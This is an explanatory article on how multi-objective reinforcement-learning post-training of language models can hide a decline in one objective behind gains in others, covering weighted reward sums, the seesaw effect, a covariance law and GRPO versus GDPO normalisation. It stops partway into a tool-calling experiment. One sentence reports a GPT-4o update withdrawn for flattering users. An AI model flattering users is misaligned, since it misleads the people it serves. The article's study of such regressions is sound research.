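# When multi-objective training hides regressions in one objective behind gains in another

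## What it means to train on several objectives at once

Multi-objective training means training one language model toward several qualities at once, such as answers that are correct, brief, safe and pleasing to users. Developers track progress with a few numbers, often a total reward or an average test score. These numbers can rise while one quality gets worse, because gains in other qualities outweigh the loss. A *hidden regression* is a decline in one objective that does not show in the numbers developers track.

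### From prompt to update

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across trillions of tokens of text. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) explains that a model at this stage continues text and has not been trained to follow instructions. Everything developers do to the model afterwards is called post-training. They usually begin by fine-tuning it on good example answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and a score for each answer determines how the model changes.

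The scores can come indirectly from people. Human raters compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second network, a reward model, to predict which answer the raters would prefer. For mathematics and code, a program can score the answer by comparing the final result with the known solution or by running the code against tests.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a plain account of the loop, which comes down to four steps:

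1. The developers present the model with a prompt.
2. The model writes responses to it.
3. One or more reward signals rate each response.
4. An update to the model's parameters makes the higher-rated responses more likely and the lower-rated ones less likely.

The loop runs many times. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 responses per question.

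An *objective* is a quality developers want the model to have, such as honesty. A *measure* is a test score developers use to judge an objective, such as the share of factual questions the model answers without making anything up. A measure can miss part of its objective, and OpenAI calls its test sets a "proxy" for how useful a model is. A *reward* is the number a single response receives for one objective during reinforcement learning. Developers use rewards to train the model and measures to evaluate it afterward, and the two may disagree.

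The *policy* is the model seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Because the probabilities add up to one, any training update that makes one kind of response more common makes other kinds rarer, including kinds that nobody meant to discourage.

The update in step 4 needs one number per response, and several objectives supply several numbers. *Scalarization* is the step that combines them. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, define it generally, as any function that turns a list of rewards into a single score. The most common choice is a weighted sum:

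s = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Here r₁ to rₙ are the rewards for the n objectives, and the weights w₁ to wₙ express how much each one is supposed to count. According to *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), existing work with several rewards generally just adds them up. The published reward for the last reinforcement-learning stage of *DeepSeek-R1* is such a sum, with terms for reasoning tasks, general requests and keeping to a single language. The reasoning term is itself an equally weighted sum of rewards for accuracy and correct formatting.

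A score of 0.8 is good if the other responses to the same prompt scored 0.3, and poor if they scored 0.95. Training therefore works with the *advantage*, which is how much better a response scored than the others sampled for comparison. The advantage sets the size and direction of the update. In its simplest form it is the response's score minus the average score of the group. (GRPO, the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1, also divides by the standard deviation of the group.)

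Take an invented prompt with two rewards, correctness and tone, each either 0 or 1 and each with weight 0.5:

| Response | Correctness | Tone | Score s | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and polite | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | +0.5 |
| Correct but curt | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Wrong but polite | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Wrong and curt | 0 | 0 | 0.0 | −0.5 |

The update pushes the model toward the top response and away from the bottom one. It treats the two in the middle identically, although only one of them answers the question, because adding the scores for the separate objectives removed the information that distinguished them.

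### Three objectives and one average

Suppose a developer has just finished a round of training a model on three objectives, each with one measure on a scale from 0 to 100. The figures are invented.

| Objective | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 70 | 76 | +6 |
| Tone | 60 | 72 | +12 |
| Honesty | 80 | 71 | −9 |
| Mean | 70 | 73 | +3 |

Anyone who reads only the bottom row will conclude that the model improved. Giving honesty somewhat more weight would not change that conclusion, because if correctness and tone are weighted equally, the composite falls only when honesty has more than half of the total weight.

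The loss of nine points can escape notice in three different places.

Suppose each response earns an honesty reward and a tone reward, and training uses their sum. Compared with a plainer, more careful answer, a confident, reassuring answer that contains a doubtful claim might lose a little on honesty but gain more on tone. Its total would then be higher, so the update would make such answers more common and raise the total reward, even though the training signal included a reward for honesty.

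The summary score can hide a regression. In this case, the developer has tested honesty and recorded the score of 71, but bases the release decision on the summary score of 73. This is the easiest of the three problems to fix, because the developer only has to read the score for each objective.

A regression won't appear in the scores if it is in a quality that nobody measures. Without the honesty row, the mean of the two remaining scores would rise from 65 to 74, so the same model would appear to have improved by nine points instead of three. No later analysis of those scores could reveal the loss, because nobody would have collected the data. OpenAI had no pre-release evaluation that tracked sycophancy when it released the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which it soon withdrew for flattering users.

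It matters which of these a developer faces, because a remedy for one may not help another. Combining rewards better does not help a quality that has no reward. A complete table of test scores will show that a quality has declined, but only after the training that caused the decline.

*Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (Lin, 2026) formally defines a hidden regression. A model has a score for each ability, and a training strategy changes each score by some amount δ. The developer names one target ability and a set of protected ones. The strategy causes a hidden regression on a protected ability j if the target's score rises (δ > 0) while j's score falls by more than a threshold ε (δ < −ε). The invented model easily meets this definition when correctness is the target, honesty is a protected ability and ε is 2.

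The definition requires the developer to decide which abilities to protect and how large a fall counts. Falls too small to count can still add up. Lin points out that if the strategies a developer accepts lower a protected ability by μ on average, T rounds of training lower it by μT. If the threshold ε is 1 point and each round lowers the ability by half a point, every round passes, but ten rounds lower it by five points.

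The result Lin presents with the definition is weaker than the definition, because it shows gains that failed to transfer rather than a loss. When Qwen-2.5 models were trained to solve programming problems, their gains on the training tasks did not carry over to harder problems or to problems in languages other than English.

Lu and Jiang use the related term *cross-objective interference* for scalarized training that improves some objectives while the others degrade. This interference can be visible, for example if the developer plots each objective separately. It produces a hidden regression when the metric being monitored does not reflect it.

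### Chosen trade-offs and Pareto improvements

A fall in one objective can be a trade-off that developers knowingly accept. DeepSeek's reasoning model tended to mix languages, mainly English and Chinese, within one chain of reasoning, so the developers added a reward equal to the proportion of words in the target language. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that this reward slightly lowered the model's performance in ablation experiments. The developers kept it because people found the output more readable.

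OpenAI's GPT-5.2 is harder to classify. At a developer town hall in January 2026, Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, conceded that the model wrote worse than the older GPT-4.5. Futurism's *Regression to Mean* quotes him as saying that OpenAI had decided, for good reason, to put most of its effort into intelligence, reasoning, coding and engineering. About the writing he said, "I think we just screwed that up." Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman admits GPT-5.2’s writing quality was “screwed up” by OpenAI* (2026) describes this as a deliberate tradeoff that OpenAI balanced badly, which seems a little generous. OpenAI chose its priorities deliberately, but it is much less clear that it chose the regression. Deciding where to put effort doesn't mean accepting a loss of known size elsewhere, and a company that had weighed and accepted the loss would have had less reason to call it a mistake.

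The strictest standard for an update is the *Pareto improvement*: no objective gets worse and at least one gets better. The invented model's update fails this standard because honesty fell by nine points. An update that raised correctness from 70 to 76 and left tone at 60 and honesty at 80 would meet it, with a mean of 72. The first update has a mean of 73, so a developer who chooses by the average would pick the model with the regression.

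A strict Pareto standard, under which no objective may get even slightly worse, would reject almost every real update, because test scores vary from run to run and, with enough measures, at least one will drop by chance. Sometimes no Pareto improvement is available, and any further gain on one objective requires a loss on another. Developers then have to choose which objectives they value more. Before that point, a loss may be avoidable, depending on how they train.

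### Negative transfer and the seesaw

The problem predates chatbots. It also arises in multi-task learning, where researchers train one network on several tasks in the hope that what it learns for one will help with the others. Usually the tasks share the lower layers of the network, and each has its own small module on top. Sharing that does harm is called *negative transfer*. *Understanding and Improving Information Transfer in Multi-Task Learning* (2020) studied networks with this structure and found that some tasks helped each other while others interfered. *Surround-View Cameras based Holistic Visual Perception for Automated Driving* (2022) notes that performance can improve on average across all tasks while a particular task does worse than it would in a model of its own.

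The name "seesaw phenomenon" comes from work on recommender systems. In *Progressive Layered Extraction (PLE)*, a paper presented at the RecSys conference in September 2020, Tang, Liu and colleagues studied the system that recommends videos to Tencent News users. The system had to predict, among other things, whether a user would watch a video past a certain threshold (a "valid view") and what fraction of the video the user would complete. They observed that existing multi-task designs often improved one prediction at the expense of another.

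They trained several designs on seven days of user logs and tested them on the eighth. The full dataset held almost a billion samples. They reported AUC for valid views and mean squared error for completion. AUC is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so higher is better. A lower mean squared error is better.

| Design | Valid view (AUC) | Completion (error) | Against separate models |
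|---|---|---|---|
| A separate model for each task | 0.6787 | 0.1321 | – |
| All lower layers shared | 0.6740 | 0.1320 | worse / about equal |
| Asymmetric sharing | 0.6823 | 0.1346 | better / worse |
| Shared layers plus task-specific layers | 0.6780 | 0.1318 | slightly worse / slightly better |
| MMOE (shared subnetworks, one gate per task) | 0.6803 | 0.1319 | better / barely better |
| PLE | 0.6831 | 0.1307 | better / better |

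These differences look tiny, and the table gives them without error ranges. Tang and colleagues say that on their platform a change of 0.1% in such figures noticeably affects viewing. Their four-week online test lends this some support. PLE raised total watch time per user by 3.57% over the separate models, while the design that shared all its lower layers reduced it by 1.79%. The trade-off was starker on a public dataset of shopping behaviour, where MMOE raised the score for predicting clicks from 0.6088 to 0.6094 but lowered the score for predicting purchases from 0.6040 to 0.5738.

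PLE keeps some subnetworks for a single task and shares others. On the Tencent data it beat the separate models on both predictions, a Pareto improvement, so the other designs' losses were avoidable. Not every pair of tasks produces a seesaw. When the researchers paired completion with click prediction, two tasks with a simpler relation, nearly all the designs matched or beat the separate models on both.

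The term has since spread to language models. *Customizable Combination of Parameter-Efficient Modules for Multi-Task Learning* (2023) applies it to fine-tuning on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, where training all of a model's parameters did poorly on one reading task. That result pulled the method's average below every other method's, so the problem was visible in the average. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), on a language model from Xiaomi, lists the "see-saw" effect among the basic difficulties of current post-training and describes it as improving one skill while causing regressions in others. Recommender research still uses the term, and *OneRank* (2026) attributes the effect to tasks that pull shared parameters in different directions.

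The term's meaning has shifted slightly. Tang and colleagues compared a joint model with separate models, one per task, and scored every task, so a drop on any of them was visible. A developer updating a chatbot mostly compares the new version with the previous one, and seldom has a separately trained model for honesty or tone as a reference for what was attainable.

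## How a rising total reward can lower one objective

Training makes high-scoring responses more common, so its effect on any one objective depends on which responses score highly. Correctness rises with the total if correct answers tend to score above average, and falls if wrong answers do. Lu and Jiang express this as a formula, the local covariance law.

### The covariance law

Covariance measures whether two quantities vary together. It is positive if responses above average on one tend to be above average on the other, and negative if they tend to be below average.

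Lu and Jiang start from an idealised update that chooses, for each prompt, the policy with the highest average score after subtracting a penalty for moving away from the old policy. The penalty is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Each response's new probability is its old probability multiplied by e^(ηs), where s is its combined score and η is the step size, then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one.

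When the step is small, e^(ηs) is close to 1 + ηs. Each response then gains or loses probability in proportion to how far its score is above or below the average for that prompt. Working out what this does to the average reward for one objective, m, gives the law:

r_m(p⁺) − r_m(p) = η · E_x[ Cov_y( r_m(x, y), s(x, y) ) ] + O(η²)

- r_m(p) is the average reward for objective m under the current policy p, and r_m(p⁺) is the average after the update.
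- x is a prompt and y is a response to it, drawn from the current policy.
- r_m(x, y) is the reward that this response earns for objective m, and s(x, y) is its combined score.
- Cov_y is the covariance across responses to one prompt, and E_x is the average over prompts.
- O(η²) is an error that shrinks with the square of the step size. "To first order" means ignoring it.

If s replaces r_m in the formula, the covariance becomes the variance of s, which is positive whenever responses to the same prompt differ in score. A small enough update then raises the total. If s is a weighted sum of the objectives, its variance is the sum of their covariances with s, each multiplied by that objective's weight. One objective's covariance can still be negative if the others outweigh it, so the same update can lower that objective.

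An objective's own covariance with a weighted sum splits up in the same way:

Cov(r_m, s) = w₁Cov(r_m, r₁) + … + wₙCov(r_m, rₙ)

One of these terms is the objective's own variance, which always helps raise it. The others depend on how the objective relates to the other objectives. *MOA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a negative relation in chatbots that play a character, where long answers with bullet points tend to score well for knowledge of the character but often break the character's style.

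### A worked example

Suppose a model can give only two responses to a maths prompt. Response A is correct but long and untidy, and response B is wrong but short and tidy. The rewards are invented for this example, and the total reward is their sum.

| Response | Correctness | Brevity | Clarity | Total | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
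| B | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 0.30 | 0.44 |

With a step size of 1, the update multiplies A's probability by e^1.3 (about 3.67) and B's by e^1.9 (about 6.69). After rescaling, B has a probability of about 0.44. The average total reward rises from 1.48 to about 1.56, and brevity and clarity both improve, but correctness falls from 0.70 to about 0.56.

For two responses, the covariance is the product of their probabilities, the difference in correctness and the difference in total reward. Here that is 0.7 × 0.3 × (1 − 0) × (1.3 − 1.9) = −0.126, so the law predicts that correctness will fall by 0.126. It actually falls by 0.138, because the law is approximate and its error is noticeable at a step size of 1. With a step size of 0.1, the predicted change is −0.0126 and the actual change is −0.0127.

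Splitting the covariance by objective shows where the loss comes from. Correctness contributes +0.21 through its own variance, brevity contributes −0.21, and clarity contributes −0.126. The first two cancel, so if the developer rewarded only correctness and brevity, A and B would tie and the update would change nothing. Adding a reward for clarity makes correctness decline. Giving correctness a weight above 1.6 would reverse the decline, because A would then have the higher total.

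If the developer keeps training with the original weights, B's probability reaches about 0.90 after five updates and passes 0.99 after ten.

### Why an objective can rise first and fall later

B always outscores A, so the sign of the covariance never changes when these are the only two responses. It can change when the model has other responses available. Suppose there is also a response C that is wrong, long and untidy and scores 0 on everything, and that the untrained model gives C 80% of the time.

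| Updates | Probability of A (= correctness) | Probability of B | Probability of C | Average total | Covariance of correctness with total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.29 | +0.15 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.80 | +0.16 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.16 | 1.36 | −0.02 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.65 | 0.03 | 1.64 | −0.11 |
| 4 | 0.21 | 0.78 | 0.01 | 1.76 | −0.10 |
| 5 | 0.13 | 0.87 | 0.00 | 1.82 | −0.07 |

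At first, A has a much higher total reward than the typical response, C, so training makes A more common. By the second update, the average total has passed A's total of 1.3, so training begins to remove A. The rewards and weights stay the same, but the mix of responses changes. A developer who checked correctness after two updates would see that it had more than doubled.

Lu and Jiang make the same point in general terms. The covariance in the law is over responses from the current policy, so its sign can change during training even if a model could do well on every objective.

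### How often it happens

Lu and Jiang trained nine open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters to see how common such losses are. They compared nine scalarization algorithms. Five combine the rewards, including an equally weighted sum ("Linear") and a method that adjusts the weights during training ("Dynamic"). The other four combine the gradients, which are the parameter changes that would raise each reward fastest. They also tested COVER, their own remedy, which raises an objective's weight when its covariance is too low.

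The six datasets cover mathematics (MATH-500 and GSM8K), instruction following (IFEval), programming (MBPP), safety (PKU-SafeRLHF) and summarisation (XSum). The mathematics rewards, each 0 or 1, come from an earlier paper with the same lead author, *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025). A response gets the accuracy reward if its final answer is right, the clarity reward if it marks its final answer and has visible steps, such as two numbered items, and the conciseness reward if it is shorter than the average of all training responses so far.

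An objective suffers cross-objective interference, under the formal definition, if two conditions hold:

1. It falls from its peak by more than a noise floor and by more than 15% of the range it covered during the run. The noise floor is the median absolute deviation of its one-step changes.
2. At least one other objective improves after that peak.

The researchers tested all ten methods on MATH-500 with three small models, using REINFORCE++, an algorithm without the clipping that GRPO uses to limit each update. Of the 30 runs, 19 met the definition, and accuracy was the objective that fell every time. Eighteen of the 19 were on two versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B, and the other was on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. With GRPO, 21 of 30 runs met the definition, all but one of them on Qwen2.5.

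The definition measures a fall from the peak, so it includes models that improved overall. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base's accuracy on MATH-500 started at 0.02, rose to about 0.50 under Linear and ended at 0.36. Anyone comparing the model only before and after training would see a large gain.

Models that had already learned to follow instructions had more room to get worse. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B started at 0.48 and ended between 0.38 and 0.46 under every method except one that barely changed the model. Two larger instruction-tuned models also became less accurate on mathematics problems. Llama3.1-8B fell from 0.50 to 0.38 and Ministral-8B from 0.74 to 0.51. Training these models is closer to updating a finished chatbot.

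Similar losses appeared outside mathematics. On MBPP, programs shrank from 73 tokens to 19, and the share that passed their tests fell from 0.565 to 0.424. On XSum, summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4, and coverage, the share of the reference summary's wording that they reproduced, fell from 0.241 to 0.054. Faithfulness, which measures how much of the model's summary matches the reference, rose from 0.155 to 0.794 over the same run, and a summary that short has little room for a mismatch.

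Changing the algorithm often changed which objective got worse. On IFEval, one method ended with one-token responses and another with responses of the maximum length. Fixed weights had a similar problem. When the weight on helpfulness increased from 0.33 to 0.45, the helpfulness score rose from 0.715 to 0.954, but the score for following the prompt's constraints fell from 0.693 to 0.626.

Most of this evidence concerns pressure to be brief. The conciseness reward compares each response with a running average, so a model must keep shortening its responses to keep earning it. The large falls came with much shorter responses. On IFEval, the conflict is partly built in, because the "helpfulness" reward rises with word count up to 150 words. The safety dataset shows no interference under Linear, but this is weak evidence about safety, because the harmlessness score was already 0.999 before training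 and the classifier behind it detects toxic language rather than compliance with dangerous requests. The experiments show that rewarding brevity can reduce accuracy, but they give much weaker grounds for expecting a similar conflict between, say, tone and honesty.

### Training on accuracy alone

Reinforcement learning can be unstable even with a single reward, so a fall in accuracy is not necessarily caused by the other objectives. Lu and Jiang checked this by training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base on each objective separately, with three runs per setting.

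| Trained on | Final accuracy | Fall from peak accuracy | Final clarity | Final length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 0.535 | 0.059 | 0.893 | 505 |
| Clarity only | 0.134 | 0.349 | 0.948 | 1,020 |
| Conciseness only | 0.000 | 0.153 | 0.000 | 2 |
| All three (Linear) | 0.359 | 0.141 | 0.992 | 113 |

Accuracy ended at 0.535 when it was the only objective and at 0.359 when the model trained on all three. Accuracy fell 0.059 from its peak even when it was the only objective, so the added objectives account for a little under 60% of the 0.141 fall in joint training. The lower peak in joint training, about 0.50 against 0.59, accounts for roughly half of the difference in final accuracy.

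The other columns show the changes in clarity and length. Training on accuracy alone had already raised clarity from 0.03 to 0.893 and cut responses from 989 tokens to 505. Adding the other two rewards raised clarity by another tenth and shortened responses to 113 tokens, but lowered accuracy by almost 18 percentage points. The control has no run that combines accuracy with just one other objective, so we can't tell which of the two added rewards lowered accuracy more.

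In *ORPG*, a separate team (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found a similar loss in a different model. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics with one reward for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens, then tested it on five problem sets with several limits on response length.

| Training | Accuracy, 2,048-token limit | Accuracy, 4,096-token limit | Accuracy, 8,192-token limit | Mean length at the highest limit |
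|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 43.8% | 53.7% | 65.5% | 3,165 |
| GRPO | 51.1% | 60.4% | 60.7% | 1,568 |
| GDPO | 51.9% | 59.0% | 59.4% | 1,392 |
| GD²PO (another variant) | 52.3% | 59.8% | 60.3% | 1,456 |

With a tight token limit, the trained models did better because they finished their answers in time, so a developer who tested only at 4,096 tokens would report a clear improvement. With the full limit, they did worse by about five or six points. The loss was largest on hard problems. On AIME-24, a set of 30 competition problems, the starting model solved 57.5% in one recorded evaluation, while the model trained with GRPO averaged 42.2%. On the easier MATH set, scores fell by at most about two points.

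Fang and colleagues were not testing the covariance law, and they compared their results with the starting model rather than with a model trained on correctness alone. Their own method, which combines a separate gradient for each reward, reached 66.7% at the full limit, so the loss was avoidable.

### Gradient conflict

Researchers in multi-task learning often attribute this kind of decline to conflicting gradients. Two objectives conflict when the cosine similarity of their gradients is negative, on a scale from 1 when the gradients point the same way to −1 when they point in opposite directions. Some methods respond by using projection to remove the part of one gradient that opposes the other.

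Lu and Jiang measured these similarities while training three models. The values were mostly zero or above and drifted toward zero, including in models whose accuracy fell. Fang and colleagues recorded no conflicts between helpfulness and safety when they simply added the two gradients. A developer checking for conflict would have had little warning of the drops in MATH-500 accuracy.

If no two objectives' gradients conflict, a small enough step along their weighted sum can't lower any of the objectives. The declines must therefore have come from the few steps where gradients did conflict, or from something first-order reasoning leaves out, such as the effects of larger steps, noise from sampling only a few responses, or differences between training and test prompts.

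### Where the covariance law fails

The law is also a first-order result, and its record is mixed. The table compares the average covariance during Linear training with the change in the test score, using figures from Lu and Jiang.

| Dataset and objective | Mean covariance (× 10⁻²) | Training prompts with negative covariance | Change in test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, accuracy | 1.44 | 0% | +0.77 |
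| XSum, faithfulness | 0.30 | 0.1% | +0.64 |
| IFEval, helpfulness | 0.03 | 42% | −0.04 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, helpfulness | −0.01 | 29% | +0.33 |
| MBPP, pass rate | 0.81 | 0% | −0.14 |
| XSum, coverage | 0.04 | 2% | −0.19 |

Lu and Jiang present the IFEval result as support. There, helpfulness had the lowest covariance of the three objectives and by far the most prompts with negative covariance, and it failed to improve. But its mean covariance was slightly positive, which should have meant a small rise, and the fall of 0.04 has a standard deviation of 0.03. On the safety dataset, helpfulness rose a lot even though its mean covariance was just below zero. The two large falls, on MBPP and XSum, both happened with positive covariance.

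MATH-500 is another of those failures. Accuracy fell from about 0.50 to 0.36 although fewer than 1% of prompts had a negative covariance. The accuracy curve rises and then falls, like correctness in the three-response example above, but the sign change that causes the fall in the example hardly appears in the measurements.

Lu and Jiang acknowledge these mismatches and explain that the law describes only a single update. That explanation seems incomplete, since a series of small updates that each raise an objective should raise it overall. One possible reason for the mismatches is that the law treats each prompt separately, while a real model uses the same parameters for all of them. A habit of answering briefly, learned on easy problems, could carry over to hard ones that need more working. If every sampled answer to a hard problem is then wrong, they all have the same accuracy reward and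 the covariance for that prompt is zero, so accuracy would fall without the covariance ever being negative.

The law predicts timing better. On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 0.08 to 0.90 in the first 35 steps, when its covariance averaged 5.7 on the scale used in the table. Accuracy then levelled off, and the covariance averaged 0.91. A developer therefore can't tell from a low covariance alone whether an objective has levelled off or is declining.

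### Why the starting model matters

The same training procedure that lowered accuracy on Qwen2.5-1.5B improved all three objectives on Qwen3-1.7B-Base under eight of the ten methods. Model size doesn't explain the difference, since Qwen2.5-7B-Base fell from 0.67 to 0.51 under Dynamic, while Qwen3-8B-Base rose from 0.31 to 0.80.

Earlier results on Qwen3-8B fit this pattern. Lu and colleagues found that accuracy under GRPO was about 0.83 whether accuracy had half or a quarter of the total weight. But those figures are averages over each run's best trade-offs, so they would not show a fall late in training.

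Fang and colleagues' results show that interference can occur in Qwen3 models too. They started from an instruction-tuned model that already solved most of the problems, while the Qwen3 models that improved were base models with more room to improve. Response length may also matter. Qwen3-8B-Base still wrote about 650 tokens per response at the end of training, compared with about 100 for the other large models. In the one Qwen3-1.7B run that met the definition of interference, responses had shrunk to about 210 tokens.

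Lu and Jiang offer a mathematical account of the difference between models. They ask when training will reach the highest possible total, using the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition:

½‖∇V‖² ≥ μ(V* − V)

V is the average total under the current model, V* is the highest attainable value and ‖∇V‖ is the size of the gradient. If μ is positive, the gradient can be close to zero only when V is close to V*, so training cannot stall far from the best total. In the derivation, μ is larger when the model already gives the best response a substantial probability, that response has a high total, and the gradient contributions of its tokens reinforce one another. Without these conditions, training may settle on responses that satisfy only the easy objectives.

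This would explain why a model that rarely produces an answer both brief and correct ends up being brief but not correct. It remains a hypothesis, because the token-level quantities in the formula take too much computation to calculate for modern language models. A training method that used an approximation brought no improvement. The guarantee also requires the model to give the whole response a high probability. If a response has 100 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.95, the whole response has a probability of about 0.6%. The formula then gives a negative μ, so the condition doesn't guarantee anything.

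A model that reaches the highest possible total can still score badly on one objective. In the example with responses A, B and C, a fully converged model always gives B, which has the highest total (1.9) but zero correctness. A better optimiser would only converge on B faster, so the developer would have to change the rewards or their weights. If there were a fourth response that was correct, brief and clear, with a total of 2.9, convergence would restore correctness, provided that the model produced this response often enough during training to learn from it.

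## What is lost when rewards are added before they are normalised

The updates in the previous section used each response's total reward directly. GRPO rescales the totals first, which changes how much each prompt and each objective influences the model. When there are several rewards, rescaling also discards information about which objectives a response met.

### How GRPO normalises a group

GRPO turns rewards into advantages in four steps:

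1. The model writes a group of responses to one prompt.
2. The algorithm adds up the rewards of each response to get its total, s.
3. It subtracts the group's average total.
4. It divides the result by the group's standard deviation, which measures how widely the totals spread.

As a formula, the advantage of response j is:

A_j = (s_j − mean(s)) / std(s)

Every token in the response then receives this advantage. The division puts prompts on a common scale, so a prompt whose totals run from 0 to 10 does not affect the model ten times as much as one whose totals run from 0 to 1.

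Liu and colleagues work through the smallest case, with two responses and two yes/no rewards. If one response earns neither reward and the other earns one, the totals are 0 and 1, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.71, so the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. If the better response earns both rewards instead, the totals are 0 and 2, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 1.41. The advantages are still −0.71 and 0.71, although the better response has met twice as many objectives. Any two unequal totals give the same advantages, because the standard deviation they are divided by grows in proportion to the gap between the totals.

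With three or more responses, the advantages can vary in size, but each still depends only on the totals. Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) prove this for graded rewards in *BalCapRL*, a study of image captioning. If the other responses in a GRPO group stay fixed, every combination of rewards with the same total gives a response the same advantage. The proof does not show how much harm this does, which depends on whether the combinations should be treated differently.

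### How one reward can dominate the total

Adding first has another effect, which does not need any ties. Suppose there are two rewards with weights w₁ and w₂, and let z₁ and z₂ be the advantages a response would get if GRPO normalised each reward on its own. The advantage from the combined total is then:

A = (w₁σ₁/σ_s) z₁ + (w₂σ₂/σ_s) z₂

Here σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the two rewards within the group, and σ_s is the standard deviation of the total. A reward's influence is therefore its weight multiplied by its standard deviation. If a developer gives equal weights to a helpfulness score with a standard deviation of 2 and a correctness reward with a standard deviation of 0.5, helpfulness has four times the influence.

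The standard deviation of a yes/no reward depends on how often responses earn it. It is about 0.5 when half of them do and about 0.1 when only 1% do. So a reward for solving hard problems starts with little influence, and a reward for correct formatting loses influence as the model masters the format. The effective weights change from prompt to prompt and from step to step, even though the developer's weights stay fixed.

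Dividing the total reward by its standard deviation changes how much a prompt counts, but cannot by itself turn a gain on that prompt into a loss, because dividing by a positive number preserves the sign of the covariance between correctness and the total. Rescaling the rewards before adding them can change that sign, because it can change their relative weights in the total.

### Normalising first

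GDPO, short for Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization, reverses the order. It has three steps:

1. For each reward k, subtract the group's mean for that reward and divide by the group's standard deviation for that reward, which gives A_k.
2. Multiply each result by its weight and add: A_sum = w₁A₁ + … + wₙAₙ.
3. Normalise these sums again across the whole training batch, which holds responses to many prompts.

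The last step stops the advantages from growing as the developer adds rewards. When Liu and colleagues left it out, some runs failed to converge.

The table compares the methods on two responses and two equally weighted yes/no rewards. The GDPO figures are from before the batch step, which rescales them all together.

| Totals of the two responses | GRPO | GRPO without the division | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
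| Equal (0 and 0, 1 and 1, or 2 and 2) | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0 and 1 | −0.71, 0.71 | −0.5, 0.5 | −0.71, 0.71 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.71, 0.71 | −0.5, 0.5 | −0.71, 0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71, 0.71 | −1, 1 | −1.41, 1.41 |

GDPO gives the strongest signal when one response beats the other on both rewards. In this example, GRPO without the division by the standard deviation, which DeepSeek-V3.2 also omits, distinguishes as many cases as GDPO. With more responses or more rewards, Liu and colleagues find that omitting the division produces only a slightly larger number of distinct advantages than standard GRPO, while GDPO produces many more.

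### Trade-offs that still cancel

Liu and colleagues also give an example with three responses, which does not work as they describe it in the January 2026 version of their paper. The rewards are r₁ = (1, 1, 0) and r₂ = (0, 0, 1). Each response has a total of 1, so GRPO gives all three an advantage of zero. The paper states that GDPO would give non-zero advantages. The arithmetic gives zero:

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
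|---|---|---|---|
| r₁ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| r₁ normalised | 0.58 | 0.58 | −1.15 |
| r₂ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| r₂ normalised | −0.58 | −0.58 | 1.15 |
| Sum with equal weights | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second reward is the exact complement of the first, so the two normalised rewards are opposites and sum to zero when weighted equally. The batch step doesn't change this, because the average across the batch is also zero. Unequal weights would produce non-zero advantages, but they would under GRPO too.

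The slip in the example matters because two opposing rewards are the kind of trade-off that can hide a regression. The invented prompt in the opening section has the same problem. In that group of four, GDPO gives both the correct but curt response and the wrong but polite one an advantage of zero, just as simple addition did.

GDPO can separate responses with equal totals when the rewards have different spreads. With yes/no rewards, the response that achieves the rarer success often gets the larger advantage. Suppose that of four responses, one is correct but long, two are wrong but short, and one is wrong and long. GRPO gives the first three an advantage of 0.5 each, while GDPO gives the correct one 0.63 and the short ones 0.37. If instead one response is wrong but short, two are correct but long, and one is wrong and long, GDPO gives the short wrong answer 0.63 and the correct ones 0.37.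 GDPO does not determine which objective matters more, so the developer still has to express that in the weights or the rewards.

With graded rewards, the advantages GDPO gives to opposite reward profiles can differ only slightly. Ye and colleagues illustrate their proof with two competing responses that score (0.20, 0.85) and (0.82, 0.18). If a third response scores either (0.9, 0.3) or (0.3, 0.9), GRPO gives it an advantage of 1.12 in both cases, while GDPO gives it 0.28 in the first case and 0.22 in the second.

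Normalising each reward also removes information about the relative sizes of the reward differences, which addition would have kept. In the previous section's example, responses A and B differed by only 0.6 in clarity, but by 1 in both correctness and brevity. GDPO scales all three differences to the same size. As a result, correctness needs a weight above 2 to stop the model from drifting toward the wrong answer, compared with above 1.6 under plain addition.

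### The tool-calling experiment

Liu and colleagues tested the methods on a task where the two rewards had different ranges. A model had to answer requests by calling external tools, such as a search function, and format its output in a fixed structure with marked sections for its reasoning, tool calls and reply. The format reward was 1 if the structure was right and 0 otherwise. The correctness reward ran from −3 to 3, depending on how well the tool names, parameter names and parameter values matched a reference answer.

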